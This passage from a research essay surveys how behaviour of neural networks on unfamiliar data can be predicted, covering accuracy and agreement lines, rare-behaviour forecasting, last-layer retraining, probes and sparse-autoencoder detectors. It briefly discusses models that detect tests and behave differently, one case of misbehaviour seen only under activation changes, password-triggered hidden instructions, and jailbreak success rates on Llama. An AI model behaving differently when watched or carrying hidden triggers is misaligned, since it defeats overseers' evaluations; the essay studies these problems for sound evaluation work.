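Part of the case for testing from outside is that an advanced model may be too complex to explain briefly. Hendrycks and Hiscott make this argument in an essay for AI Frontiers, although they would rather study representations than rely on tests. They point out that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, whereas a person can work with an explanation of about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is a billion times shorter. If so short a description could capture what the model does, they argue, developers could probably have built a far smaller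 model. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

This is a good argument against a short description of everything a model does, but a narrower question can still have a short answer. "Beyond 0.75 the output is a straight line" described the four-neuron network's extrapolation exactly, and it would still be true if the network had a million more neurons with thresholds below 0.75. The argument also applies to behavioural summaries, since a test score is even shorter than a paragraph and leaves out even more of the rare cases.

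Interpretability researchers reply that testers are giving up useful evidence. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* argues that auditors who have the weights, activations and gradients can mount stronger attacks on a model, interpret it more thoroughly and retrain it to see what it can do. Apollo Research, which contributed to that paper, wants evaluators to explain a system's behaviour as well as detect it. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, make a similar argument about external evaluations of general-purpose models.

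Lee and colleagues support the reply with a case from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Models scored well on the popular datasets, but they could often give the right answer after seeing only one of the two sentences. Researchers discovered such shortcuts by experiment and intuition, then built harder test sets by hand. Lee and colleagues hope that interpretability will reveal shortcuts before anyone has guessed them. They concede that current methods often fall short, because changing one feature may affect several behaviours, and the same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one. The reply is therefore largely unproven so far, and in their own example a behavioural test exposed the shortcut, once someone thought of hiding a sentence.

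### Accuracy on the line

Until a few years ago, theory was little help in predicting a model's accuracy on unfamiliar data from its test score alone. The standard results bounded the difference between its accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data by a measure of the distance between the two kinds of data. If that distance was large, the bound allowed almost any accuracy on the unfamiliar data.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a much more regular pattern. They trained many models on the same data and plotted each model's accuracy on a familiar test set against its accuracy on an unfamiliar one. The study covered more than 3,000 models, from neural networks to much older methods such as nearest neighbours. On many pairs of test sets, the points fell almost exactly on a line. The line accounted for 99.5% of the variation among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10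 and tested on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of similar images, and for 98.4% when models were tested on satellite photographs from later years than the training images. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data only moved it along the line.

The line is straight only when both accuracies are plotted on a probit scale. The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1 and about 97.7% becomes 2. One percentage point therefore covers more distance near the top of the scale than near 50%. One published fit for CIFAR-10.1 has a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216, and applying it doesn't require examining a network's internals. A classifier with 95% accuracy on familiar images has a probit value of 1.645, which gives 0.842 × 1.645 − 0.216 ≈ 1.169, or 88% on the new images. A classifier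 with 90% accuracy on familiar images should score about 81%.

Under some shifts, the models' accuracies did not fall on a line, and accuracy on familiar data was almost useless for predicting accuracy on unfamiliar data. Camelyon17 is a collection of lymph node tissue images in which the classifier must detect breast cancer that has spread. The unfamiliar images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Among models that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance on this task, to 95%. Language models can diverge in the same way, as copies of BERT did after fine-tuning on the same sentences.

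### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

To draw the line, one needs correct labels for the unfamiliar data, and anyone who has those can simply measure the accuracy. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way round this. The agreement between two classifiers is the share of inputs to which they give the same answer, right or wrong, so no labels are required. For neural networks, Baek and colleagues observed that whenever accuracies lie on a line, agreements do too, and the two lines have nearly the same slope *a* and intercept *b*:

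Φ⁻¹(accuracy of h on OOD data) = a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy of h on ID data) + b

Φ⁻¹(agreement of h and h′ on OOD data) = a · Φ⁻¹(agreement of h and h′ on ID data) + b

A tester can therefore run several networks on both datasets, fit *a* and *b* to their agreements, and put each network's known ID accuracy into the first equation. For CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For the classifier that is 95% accurate on familiar images, it predicts 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, compared with 87.9% from the line fitted with labels. A refined version of the method also uses each network's agreement with the others on the new data. It needs at least three networks, which can be snapshots from a single training run.

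| Unfamiliar data | Variation explained by the accuracy line | Variation explained by the agreement line | Average error of the estimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (new images, similar sources) | 99.9% | 99.7% | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (another such set) | 99.9% | 99.6% | 3.93 |
| ImageNetV2 (new images, similar sources) | 99.7% | 99.3% | 2.06 |
| Satellite images from later years | 99.8% | 99.5% | 1.30 |
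| Wildlife photographs from new camera traps | 73.8% | 42.4% | 4.95 |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 26.3% | 22.6% | 5.47 |

Baek and colleagues put the average error at 2 points or less where agreement is on the line, though their figure for CIFAR-10.2 is nearly twice that. The last two rows matter more in practice. The method does worse on those datasets, but the tester can tell from the scattered agreements that it will, and competing methods came with no such warning.

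Nobody has fully explained why the two lines should match. They can match only if networks make different mistakes. If every network made the same mistakes on the new data, they would agree perfectly however inaccurate they were, and the tester would conclude that they worked well. This is a risk with models that start from the same pretrained network and are only lightly trained further. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared three ways of making such models differ. Starting each model's last layer from different random values produced enough disagreement, but shuffling the training examples or giving each model a different subset did not. On questions about Reddit posts, the average relative error was 3.5% with random last layers, 9.6% with shuffling and 13.9% with subsets.

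Researchers now use agreement to check large language models too. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) describes using three models from different developers to infer people's ethnicity from their names. Across eight settings, the rank correlation between the models' agreement and their accuracy was 0.98. In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026), four models read the direction of symbols on eye charts. All four gave the same answer for only 32% of symbols in their fast mode, yet each model agreed with the majority about as often as it was correct. The best model agreed 97.2% of the time and was correct 97.0% of the time, while one of the weakest agreed 44.2% of the time and was correct 43.0% of the time. The correlation was 0.998, though each model's own answers had helped to form the majority. Each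 correlation is based on only eight data points, so the evidence is weak, and neither result shows what happens when the models share a misconception.

Results were less encouraging in a much broader comparison, *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested ten methods of predicting accuracy without labels, including agreement, on 1,444 trained models and 29 unfamiliar datasets. Most methods did well on artificially corrupted versions of familiar images, the kind of shift that earlier papers had mostly used. They generally failed on natural shifts, such as a new artistic style or a different camera location. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) suggests that this is because the methods take all their evidence from the model being evaluated, so a shift that biases the model's answers also biases the estimate. It proposes consulting a second,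 broadly trained model.

### When the line reverses

Accuracy on the line seemed to be evidence that classifiers don't often rely on shortcuts, which are correlations that hold in familiar data but fail elsewhere. If they did, one would expect some of the best performers on familiar data to be among the worst on unfamiliar data, but the plots mostly showed that classifiers that did better on one also did better on the other. Later work has weakened this inference.

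In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed that errors in the training labels can reverse the slope of the line. In one experiment, they trained classifiers to tell whether a handwritten digit was less than 5, coloured the digits so that colour was weakly linked to the label, and mislabelled some of the training images. The unfamiliar test set had correct labels and a weaker link with colour. Classifiers that did better on familiar data also did better on the unfamiliar set when few training labels were wrong, but did worse on it when many were. They found the same reversal with satellite images, but only if training continued until the networks had fitted the wrong labels. Stopping early preserved the usual slope. A tester who knows how noisy the labels were and how long training lasted therefore has some warning of a reversal without examining the network's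 activations.

The benchmarks may also have been too easy. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derived the conditions under which a change in the data will expose a model's reliance on shortcuts, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading benchmarks still show accuracy on the line, so their shifts do not test whether a model relies on shortcuts. This doesn't establish how often shifts that expose shortcuts occur in real use, but it means that finding accuracy on the line across many benchmarks is poor evidence that they are rare.

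Even a dataset with a strong upward line can contain a large group of inputs for which the line slopes down. Suppose 1,000 unfamiliar images include 200 on which a shortcut misleads. Classifier A, the better one on familiar data, gets 720 of the ordinary images right and 60 of the misleading ones, for a total of 78%. Classifier B gets 640 and 100, for a total of 74%. A wins overall, but B is the better choice for anyone who will meet mainly the misleading kind. (The numbers are invented.)

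Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard datasets for such groups. Their algorithm uses one set of models to select unfamiliar examples on which higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy, then tests the selection on different models. For chest X-rays from a new source, the correlation across models was 0.86 on all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a selected 55,000, so the remaining quarter evidently pulled the overall figure up. The selected images weren't just the hardest ones, since the correlation was only weak on the images misclassified most often. They also shared medical features. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs and on patients whose central chest area appeared enlarged.

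The size of these groups varied widely. In PACS, a set of drawings and photographs, the largest group with a clearly negative correlation made up only 6% of the unfamiliar images. The search also requires correct labels for the unfamiliar data, so testers can use it to explain a misleading average afterwards, but not to detect one without labels. In the published abstract, the researchers claim only that pooling unlike examples can produce the upward line, whereas in an earlier version they said that it often does. The X-ray result still shows that a correlation of 0.86 is not a safe basis for choosing a model for a particular group of patients.

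### Testing for a rule

All of these methods predict a score. An active tester can also choose inputs that show whether a model has learnt a particular rule. A commenter on Shlegeris's post suggested measuring how much ability a language model loses when its text is written backwards or in a simple cipher. If the model works out the situation before putting it into words, it should lose less ability than if it has learnt only which words follow which.

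Keyon Vafa and colleagues ran tests of this kind in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for journeys through Manhattan. The models nearly always proposed turns that the street plan allows, which is the usual test of whether a model has learnt the map, but they often failed two further tests. The first checks that a model allows the same onward journeys after two different routes to the same corner. The second checks that, when two routes lead to different corners, the model allows some onward journey after only one of them. The map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' directions contained streets that do not and could not exist, and many of the generated routes failed when the researchers introduced unexpected detours. Models trained on random routes formed better maps than those trained on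 efficient ones, probably because they had seen more of the possible turns.

This behavioural forecast succeeded. The two tests showed that the model's map was incoherent, which implies trouble off the usual routes. The researchers had to know the true map, though they didn't have to trace a circuit, and no such standard exists for most of what a language model does.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues asked a similar question about physics. Kepler could predict where planets would be, and Newton later found a law that explained those predictions and much else. The researchers trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted planets' paths accurately, then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. If the model had organised its knowledge of orbits around Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough for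 it to predict the other forces correctly. Its predictions were poor, and the formula the researchers fitted to them made no physical sense and changed with the sample of solar systems. The model seems to have learnt a collection of separate rules that worked for orbits.

Retraining changes the weights, so this method goes further than asking the model questions, but it doesn't require anyone to interpret the weights. A model might represent something like Newton's law and still fail to use it after brief retraining on a new task. The result is therefore a good reason not to rely on the model for new physics problems, but weaker evidence about what the model contains.

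### Forecasting rare behaviour

Some failures are so rare that a tester will probably never see one. A model may behave well in thousands of tests and then give dangerous advice once it handles billions of requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues describe a way to predict such failures from a much smaller sample.

A language model's answers are partly random, so every query has an *elicitation probability*, p, which is the chance that it will produce the unwanted behaviour. If the unwanted output is a specific text, the tester can calculate p from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token, without waiting for the model to write the text. This works even if p is one in a billion. Most queries have a negligible p, and the danger comes from the few with the highest values.

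The researchers therefore study how the highest values grow as the sample gets larger. They convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ should fall roughly in a straight line as ψ rises. The tester fits that line to the worst queries in the sample and extends it to higher scores.

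Suppose, using invented figures that follow the method's formula, that the worst query in a typical hundred has p = 10<sup>−9</sup> and the worst in a typical thousand has p = 10<sup>−6</sup>. The tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by a third, from −9 to −6. On the fitted line, each further tenfold increase shrinks it by a third again, to −4, then −2.67, then −1.78. The worst of a million queries should therefore produce the behaviour about one time in 60, although a tester who ran the original thousand would almost certainly have seen nothing. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could work for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested, for behaviours that included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking power-seeking actions.

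The method depends on near misses among the tested queries. A model with a small chance of misbehaving on some queries will probably have a larger chance on others, and the sample shows the trend. The narrow spike added earlier to the four-neuron network gives no such signal, because it leaves the output unchanged everywhere else. The forecast would also miss a hidden instruction triggered only by an exact password. Jones and colleagues also assume that later queries will come from the same source as the tested ones, so they extrapolate only to more queries of the same kind.

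### Single inputs and unsampled inputs

A doctor who knows that a model is forecast to be 88% accurate still doesn't know whether it will misread a particular patient's scan. The model's stated confidence, the obvious guide, is least reliable on unfamiliar inputs, where it is most needed. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compares image classifiers on familiar and unfamiliar varieties of the same broad categories. On the unfamiliar varieties, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 percentage points in three of the four datasets, while confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points across all four. Confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model's internal activations may be a better guide, as *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) found for judgements about familiar kinds of computer code.

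Nearly all of these methods also need a sample of the new data. Agreement on the line needs the tissue images from the new hospital, though not the right answers for them. Someone in 2026 who wants to know how a model will handle the requests of 2028 has neither the requests nor the right answers. The best available substitute is to use a sample from some other unfamiliar source and assume that the next change will resemble the last one.

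Language models may also behave differently when they are being tested. If a model can detect a test, then real use is out-of-distribution relative to everything the tester has recorded. All the recorded conversations are tests, just as all the doctors in the translation system's records were men. Recording more conversations doesn't help, because each new query is another test. Comparing several models doesn't help either if all of them can detect tests.

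Claude Sonnet 4.5, described earlier, probably had this problem. Its misbehaviour appeared only when the testers changed its activations, which a tester limited to inputs and outputs cannot do. Such a tester can try to write more realistic tests or reuse requests from real users, and both reduce the differences from real use that the model might detect. Shlegeris thought behavioural study could help prevent deception but said he would not want to rely on it. Records of real use would show whether the model behaves differently outside tests, but they become available only after people already depend on the model.

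## Predicting from the late layers

The late layers of a network are the easiest to study because little computation remains between them and the output. In a typical image classifier, for each class, the last layer multiplies each activation it receives by a weight and adds up the products. The network outputs the class with the highest total. Getting those activations for an unfamiliar image requires running the network on it, so late layers help with prediction only if what researchers learn from them on some inputs also holds for others.

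### Good features with the wrong weights

Some of the best evidence that it can carry over comes from networks that have learnt shortcuts. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks to tell waterbirds from landbirds using Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background matches the bird in all but 240 of the 4,795 training images, so a network can classify most of them correctly from the background alone. One network's accuracy was only 73.8% on its worst group, which is the combination of bird and background, out of four, on which it was least accurate.

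The network seems to have learnt to recognise birds even so. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its worst-group accuracy rose to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. Another network, trained on images whose backgrounds always matched the bird, scored 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary images and 94% on grey ones. These networks may have learnt about birds from ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs on which they had already trained, but the researchers found similar results on other datasets without this pretraining.

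They also noticed that the network's score for a combined image was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird and the background alone. This makes its behavior on some new combinations predictable. Suppose, with invented scores, that a certain duck contributes +2, a certain forest contributes −3, and a positive total means "waterbird". The total is −1, so the network will call the duck in the forest a landbird, even if it has never seen a duck in a forest. Running 1,000 birds and 1,000 backgrounds through the network separately would give approximate scores for a million combinations, without anyone needing to know how the early layers detect feathers or trees.

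Because the network already contained the useful features, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced only its last layer. They fitted the new layer to a small set of examples in which every group was equally common, so the shortcut no longer helped.

| Task | Shortcut | Worst-group accuracy before → after | Average accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
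| Blond hair or not (CelebA) | Sex of the person | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| How two sentences relate (MultiNLI) | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not (CivilComments) | Mention of a social group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The averages fell because they weight each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually gives the right answer. The worst-group results were competitive with those of Group DRO, a leading method that trains the whole network using group labels.

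A harder test used images made of two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which are easy to tell apart, and the bottom half showed one of two classes that are harder to tell apart, drawn from other digits, clothing, or cars and trucks. When each digit always appeared with the same bottom class in training, the networks relied entirely on the digit and scored 0% on the worst group of mismatched images. A linear classifier fitted to their late activations could still identify the bottom half with high accuracy when it showed digits or clothing. It failed on cars and trucks unless training had included a few mismatched images.

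As the 0% result shows, a network may not use the information a probe finds in it. Predicting what the network will do with its existing last layer also requires reading that layer's weights.

Retraining the last layer has limits as a repair too. Someone must already suspect the shortcut to collect examples that break it. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried the method on more realistic medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve the worst group's accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Some biases also seem to lie in earlier layers. When an object's shape and texture conflict, a standard ImageNet network classifies by shape 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on images with the texture removed, whereas training a whole network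 on such images gives 81.4%.

### Outputs that drift to a constant

On very unfamiliar inputs, a network's answer may hardly depend on the input. According to *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023), deep networks' predictions often approach a fixed value as inputs move further from the training data. This value is often close to the best guess possible without seeing the input. For example, a classifier trained on 70% cat pictures and 30% dog pictures would tend towards a 70% probability of "cat" for any sufficiently strange picture. Researchers had generally expected erratic answers on such inputs, often given with high confidence.

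The arithmetic of the last layer suggests how this can happen. The layer usually computes each class's total by adding a learnt constant to a weighted sum of activations. If a strange input activates few of the features the network has learnt, the weighted sum is small and the constants largely determine the answer. Someone who knew that a certain kind of input had this effect could predict the output from the constants alone, without tracing the early layers.

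This is compatible with the theorem of Xu and colleagues that ReLU networks become linear far from their training data, because a constant is a straight line with a slope of zero. The output of the four-neuron network from the earlier example rises at a constant rate for inputs above 0.75 and stays at 0 for negative inputs, where every neuron is off. That 0 is a poor blind guess, though, since the average of x² between 0 and 1 is a third. The two results also concern inputs that are unfamiliar in different ways. Xu and colleagues make an input larger and larger along a fixed direction, whereas blur or noise can make a photograph unrecognisable while every pixel stays within its normal range.

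The drift toward a constant answer has exceptions, and it does little to prevent confident errors on mildly unfamiliar inputs. As described earlier, accuracy fell much further than confidence on new varieties of familiar categories. As inputs become less familiar, a network may therefore often be wrong but still fairly confident before its answers settle near the constant.

### Faults that begin in the early layers

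A shortcut can be corrected at the last layer because the useful features are still present there. Other changes in the data damage the features themselves. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained existing image classifiers a little further on a small labelled sample of the new data. They updated one block of layers at a time and froze the rest, to see which block most needed adjusting.

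The best part of the network depended on the type of change. The first block was best for corrupted images, a middle block for new varieties of the same categories, and the last layer for changes in how images relate to labels. The last layer was best on Waterbirds and CelebA, in agreement with Kirichenko and colleagues.

| Change in the data | Best block to adjust | Accuracy without adjustment | Accuracy after adjusting the best block | Accuracy after adjusting all layers |
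|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | First | 52.6% | 82.8% | 79.9% |
| Corrupted ImageNet images | First | 18.2% | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| New varieties within 30 categories | Middle | 58.6% | 81.2% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with its labels reversed | Last | 0% | 93.8% | 85.9% |

The four-neuron network shows why changing the last layer's weights may not help. If a faulty sensor reverses the sign of every input, 0.6 arrives as −0.6 and 0.9 as −0.9. All four neurons output zero for both, so the network gives the same output for both, whatever the last layer's weights are. Reversing the signs of the weights into the neurons repairs the network completely.

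Lee, Chen and colleagues proved a general version for two-layer ReLU networks. If an invertible matrix A transforms every input and the right answers stay the same, replacing the first layer's weight matrix B with BA<sup>−1</sup> undoes the change. They also proved that if every right answer is multiplied by a constant, adjusting the last layer is always enough, but adjusting the first layer may not be. Real corruptions aren't always invertible. Pixelation, for example, destroys detail that no matrix can restore.

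In another experiment, the researchers added random noise to the weights of a chosen block. When they added it to the first block, retraining that block brought accuracy to 92.5%, but retraining the last layer brought it only to 33.7%. When they added it to the last layer, retraining that layer gave 91.8% and retraining the first block gave 37.4%.

The choice of layer also mattered for the tissue images from a new hospital, where accuracy on familiar data had barely predicted performance. One network's accuracy at the new hospital rose from 86.2% to 95.6% when the researchers adjusted only its first layer, and to 90.1% when they adjusted only its last. But the first layer's advantage depended on the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights during training. With a different optimiser, the network scored 96.2% before any adjustment and between 95.0% and 96.9% afterwards, whichever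 layers the researchers adjusted.

These experiments are about repair, so they bear on prediction only indirectly. If no new last layer can recover the right answers, the late activations no longer carry the information they carried on clean images, and a label based on clean images may now be wrong. Predicting this without running corrupted images would require knowing how the early layers respond to corruption.

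That is a reason to pay attention to the early layers, though not necessarily to trace them. The researchers also tried to find the right layers automatically by measuring the gradient that the labelled new examples produced for each layer's weights, relative to the size of those weights. In the experiments with added noise, this measure was highest for the damaged block, so the researchers could locate the fault from a small labelled sample without knowing what the block computed.

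### How well probes and SAE features carry over

The last layer is also not always the best place for a probe. In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) froze the weights of publicly available image networks and fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer. In one set of experiments, they trained these classifiers only on familiar data and tested them on unfamiliar data, which resembles the situation of anyone who builds a probe now and hopes to rely on it later.

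The probes on earlier layers often generalized much better. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 79.4% for a probe on the last layer's inputs and 87.1% for the best earlier probe. On CelebA, the figures were 56.0% and 82.0%. On MultiCelebA, which has more than one shortcut, they were 20.8% and 46.0%, so even the better probe was wrong about most of the worst group. The gains from using earlier layers were smaller for other changes, at two to five percentage points on noisy CIFAR-10 images and at most about two on ImageNet pictures in unusual styles.

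Uselis and Oh then trained the probes on plentiful unfamiliar data to see how much usable information each layer contained. In ResNets, a common kind of convolutional network, the best earlier layer beat the last by 16.8 points on coloured digits and 6.3 points on noisy CIFAR-10 images. In vision transformers, which are closer in design to language models, the advantage on the same datasets was only 1.1 and 1.3 points, and on noisy CIFAR-100 images the earlier layers did slightly worse than the last. The result may therefore not extend to language models.

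Uselis and Oh's findings are compatible with those of Kirichenko and colleagues. On Waterbirds, probes trained with plenty of unfamiliar data reached 93.9% accuracy using the final layer's features and 94.0% using those of the layer before. Probes trained only on familiar data reached 79.4% and 86.7%. Both layers contain the information about birds, but probes trained only on familiar data are worse at finding it in the final layer.

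To find out why, Uselis and Oh measured how far new images lay from training images of the same group, compared with how far the training images lay from each other. In the intermediate layers, the two distances were similar. In the last layer before the output, new images from under-represented groups lay noticeably further away, so a boundary drawn between the training images can put them on the wrong side. Uselis and Oh suggest that the final features have become too specialised to the training data, possibly because the network memorised its few examples from those groups.

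The main practical difficulty is choosing which layer to probe. Uselis and Oh chose it by testing the probes on a sample of unfamiliar data, and the best layer varied by dataset. An early-middle layer did well on CelebA, while one near the end was best on Waterbirds. Without such a sample, we wouldn't know which probe to trust. A better probe also does not change the network's own answer, which still comes from the final features.

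The evidence for SAE features is less reassuring. The refusal feature described earlier did not carry over from chats to ordinary web pages. Bushnaq and Chughtai also report that the features an SAE learns depend heavily on its training data. Even two SAEs trained on the same data with the same settings learn different features if they start from different random values, so a feature that a researcher labels in one may have no counterpart in the other.

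### Using an SAE to detect unfamiliar inputs

An SAE might still be useful on unfamiliar inputs if one uses its failures as a signal instead of relying on its labels. This is the approach of Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*. An SAE trained on familiar activations should have trouble with unfamiliar ones. It may reconstruct them poorly, or need many dictionary items, including ones it seldom uses. The researchers combine both signs in an "energy score":

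energy = (reconstruction error) / s + Σ z<sub>i</sub> · log((1 − p<sub>i</sub>) / p<sub>i</sub>)

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, z<sub>i</sub> is how strongly item i is active, and p<sub>i</sub> is the share of training examples on which it was active. The logarithm is 0 for an item active half the time and about 4.6 for one active 1% of the time, so rare items raise the score most.

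Suresh and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch so they could be sure what was unfamiliar to it. They used simple children's stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no spelling mistakes. The model read one character at a time, so a typo could not change how the text was divided into tokens. When the researchers added a typo to every word, the activations in a later-middle layer needed nearly 30% more dictionary items than for clean text. The average energy score was 527.9 for clean stories, 558.0 for modern poetry, 568.7 for stories with typos in half the words, and 600.4 for Shakespeare.

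The researchers compared the score with two simpler measures, entropy and Mahalanobis distance. Entropy is the model's uncertainty about the next token. Mahalanobis distance is how far an activation lies from the cloud of familiar ones, allowing for the cloud's shape. The researchers rated all three by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of clean and altered texts.

| Measure | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
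|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The SAE helped, but Mahalanobis distance, which needs no SAE, came fairly close. The choice of layer made little difference. Scores from the first and last layers flagged mostly the same texts as unfamiliar, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. However, the researchers compared the layers using text with typos in 80% of words, which is the easy case, and the choice of layer might matter more for subtler changes. The energy score was also stable across SAEs trained from different random starting values, although the SAEs' individual features differed.

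Recognising an unfamiliar input is only part of predicting what the model will do with it. Suresh and colleagues offer some evidence that the number of dictionary items needed to represent a model's activations is connected to its accuracy. When they added typos to the questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the language model Llama 3.1 8B answered fewer correctly and its activations needed more dictionary items. With typos in 5% of words, its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. On a version of the exam designed to exclude questions the model might have memorised, accuracy fell less, from 53.7% to 46.3%, even with typos in 75% of words. These are averages, so they do not show that the count of dictionary items can identify which answers will be wrong.

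Jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's refusals, provide a more direct test. The researchers gave Llama 9,938 of them, and 46% succeeded. Among the 100 dictionary items most correlated with success, an average of 10.2 were active on successful prompts and 5.3 on unsuccessful ones. Some difference was inevitable, because the researchers had selected the items for that correlation. A classifier that used only the number of extra active items correctly identified 67.4% of successful jailbreaks and 68.0% of unsuccessful ones, compared with 50% of each for random guessing. So the SAE helps predict what the model will do, but not reliably for a single prompt.

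Suresh and colleagues then adjusted the layers before the SAE so that jailbreak prompts produced activations closer to the average for refused prompts. The success rate on new jailbreaks fell from 46% to 7%, with almost no loss on MMLU. This shows that the overall activation pattern influences refusal, but not which features matter, since making the whole pattern resemble a refused prompt's could work even if many of its features played no part.

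A similar adjustment raised Llama's accuracy on questions about error-filled speech transcripts from 49.5% to 58.3%. But it raised accuracy on the clean versions nearly as much, from 60.0% to 67.9%. Most of the improvement may therefore come from extra training on the task rather than from correcting an unfamiliar state.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

Using the energy score doesn't require knowing what each SAE feature means. Many other uses of SAEs do require this, and Bushnaq and Chughtai's objection to studying activations in isolation applies to them. They distinguish *features of the activations*, which describe patterns in the numbers a layer produces, from *features of the model*, which are the quantities the model uses in its computations. Features of the activations may mislead anyone who uses them to predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

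In one example, a model receives two numbers, x and y, and in its training data the point (x, y) always lies on a complicated curve. The model treats the numbers as independent and doesn't use the curve. Someone studying the activations will find the curve anyway, because it is in the data, and may wrongly conclude that the model computes position along the curve.

A simpler curve shows what goes wrong. Suppose a model adds its two inputs, x and y, and that y = x² throughout training, with x between 0 and 1. Position along the curve then predicts the output for every familiar input perfectly. Now the model receives x = 0 and y = 1, a point off the curve. Its x value matches the start of the curve, where the output is 0, and its y value matches the end, where the output is 2, but the model returns 1.

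In Bushnaq and Chughtai's example, the objects are blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Later layers of the model read colour and shape separately. But an SAE with four dictionary items will learn one item for each combination, because training rewards it for using as few items at once as possible. It can then describe a red circle with the single item "red circle" instead of the two items "red" and "circle".

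The difference matters most when a combination is missing from the SAE's training data. Let the first coordinate of the activation be +1 for red and −1 for blue, and the second +1 for square and −1 for circle. An SAE trained without red circles learns the items (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A red circle is (1, −1). The SAE can add its items but not subtract them, so no combination of them comes closer to that point than using none. The reconstruction error is therefore large, and a monitor based on it would flag the state as unfamiliar, even though the later layers still read "red" and "circle" correctly.

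The same problem can arise when a model does use a curve. Its later layers might divide the curve into 100 pieces, with shorter pieces where precision matters, while an SAE divides it differently, into 500. All 500 might look meaningful to a researcher even though few correspond to anything the model uses. The neurons that approximate x² are a smaller example of this problem, because their activations can vary in many directions but the next layer reads only one.

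One reply is to intervene on the activations. In the curve example, a researcher can change x while keeping y fixed. The output then changes by the same amount as x, which shows that the model treats the two separately. In the other example, she can change colour alone and check that only the computations related to colour respond. The interventions must break the pattern in the familiar data, because moving the activations from one point on the curve to another would confirm the wrong explanation every time. Even interventions that do this do not show which unfamiliar inputs will activate the feature.

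Another reply is to use information from several layers, which Bushnaq and Chughtai themselves recommend. Besides looking for features that describe a layer's activations briefly, one can look for features that make its connections to other layers simple. "Colour" and "shape" would do well on the second criterion, because each feeds a separate later computation. Transcoders, which learn to imitate what a layer does to its input, and crosscoders, which find features shared between layers, both use such information. In January 2025, Bushnaq and Chughtai doubted that the standard version of any public method could handle all their examples. They also suggested splitting up the weights directly.

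A commenter on their argument objected that nobody can judge from the weights alone whether a model is safe. Similarly, the person tracing the four-neuron network could not call its output an error without knowing the task. The commenter also pointed out that researchers can use interpretability to show what a model computes, but have difficulty using it to show that the model lacks a concept it should have. Unfamiliar inputs may expose such a gap, and neither an SAE nor a probe will find a feature that the model never learnt.

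## Experiments on models that agree in training and differ beyond it

Most of the evidence on late layers comes from studies of a few networks each. To test whether anything observable on familiar inputs can predict how a network behaves on unfamiliar ones, researchers need many networks that behave alike on the familiar inputs but differently on the unfamiliar ones.

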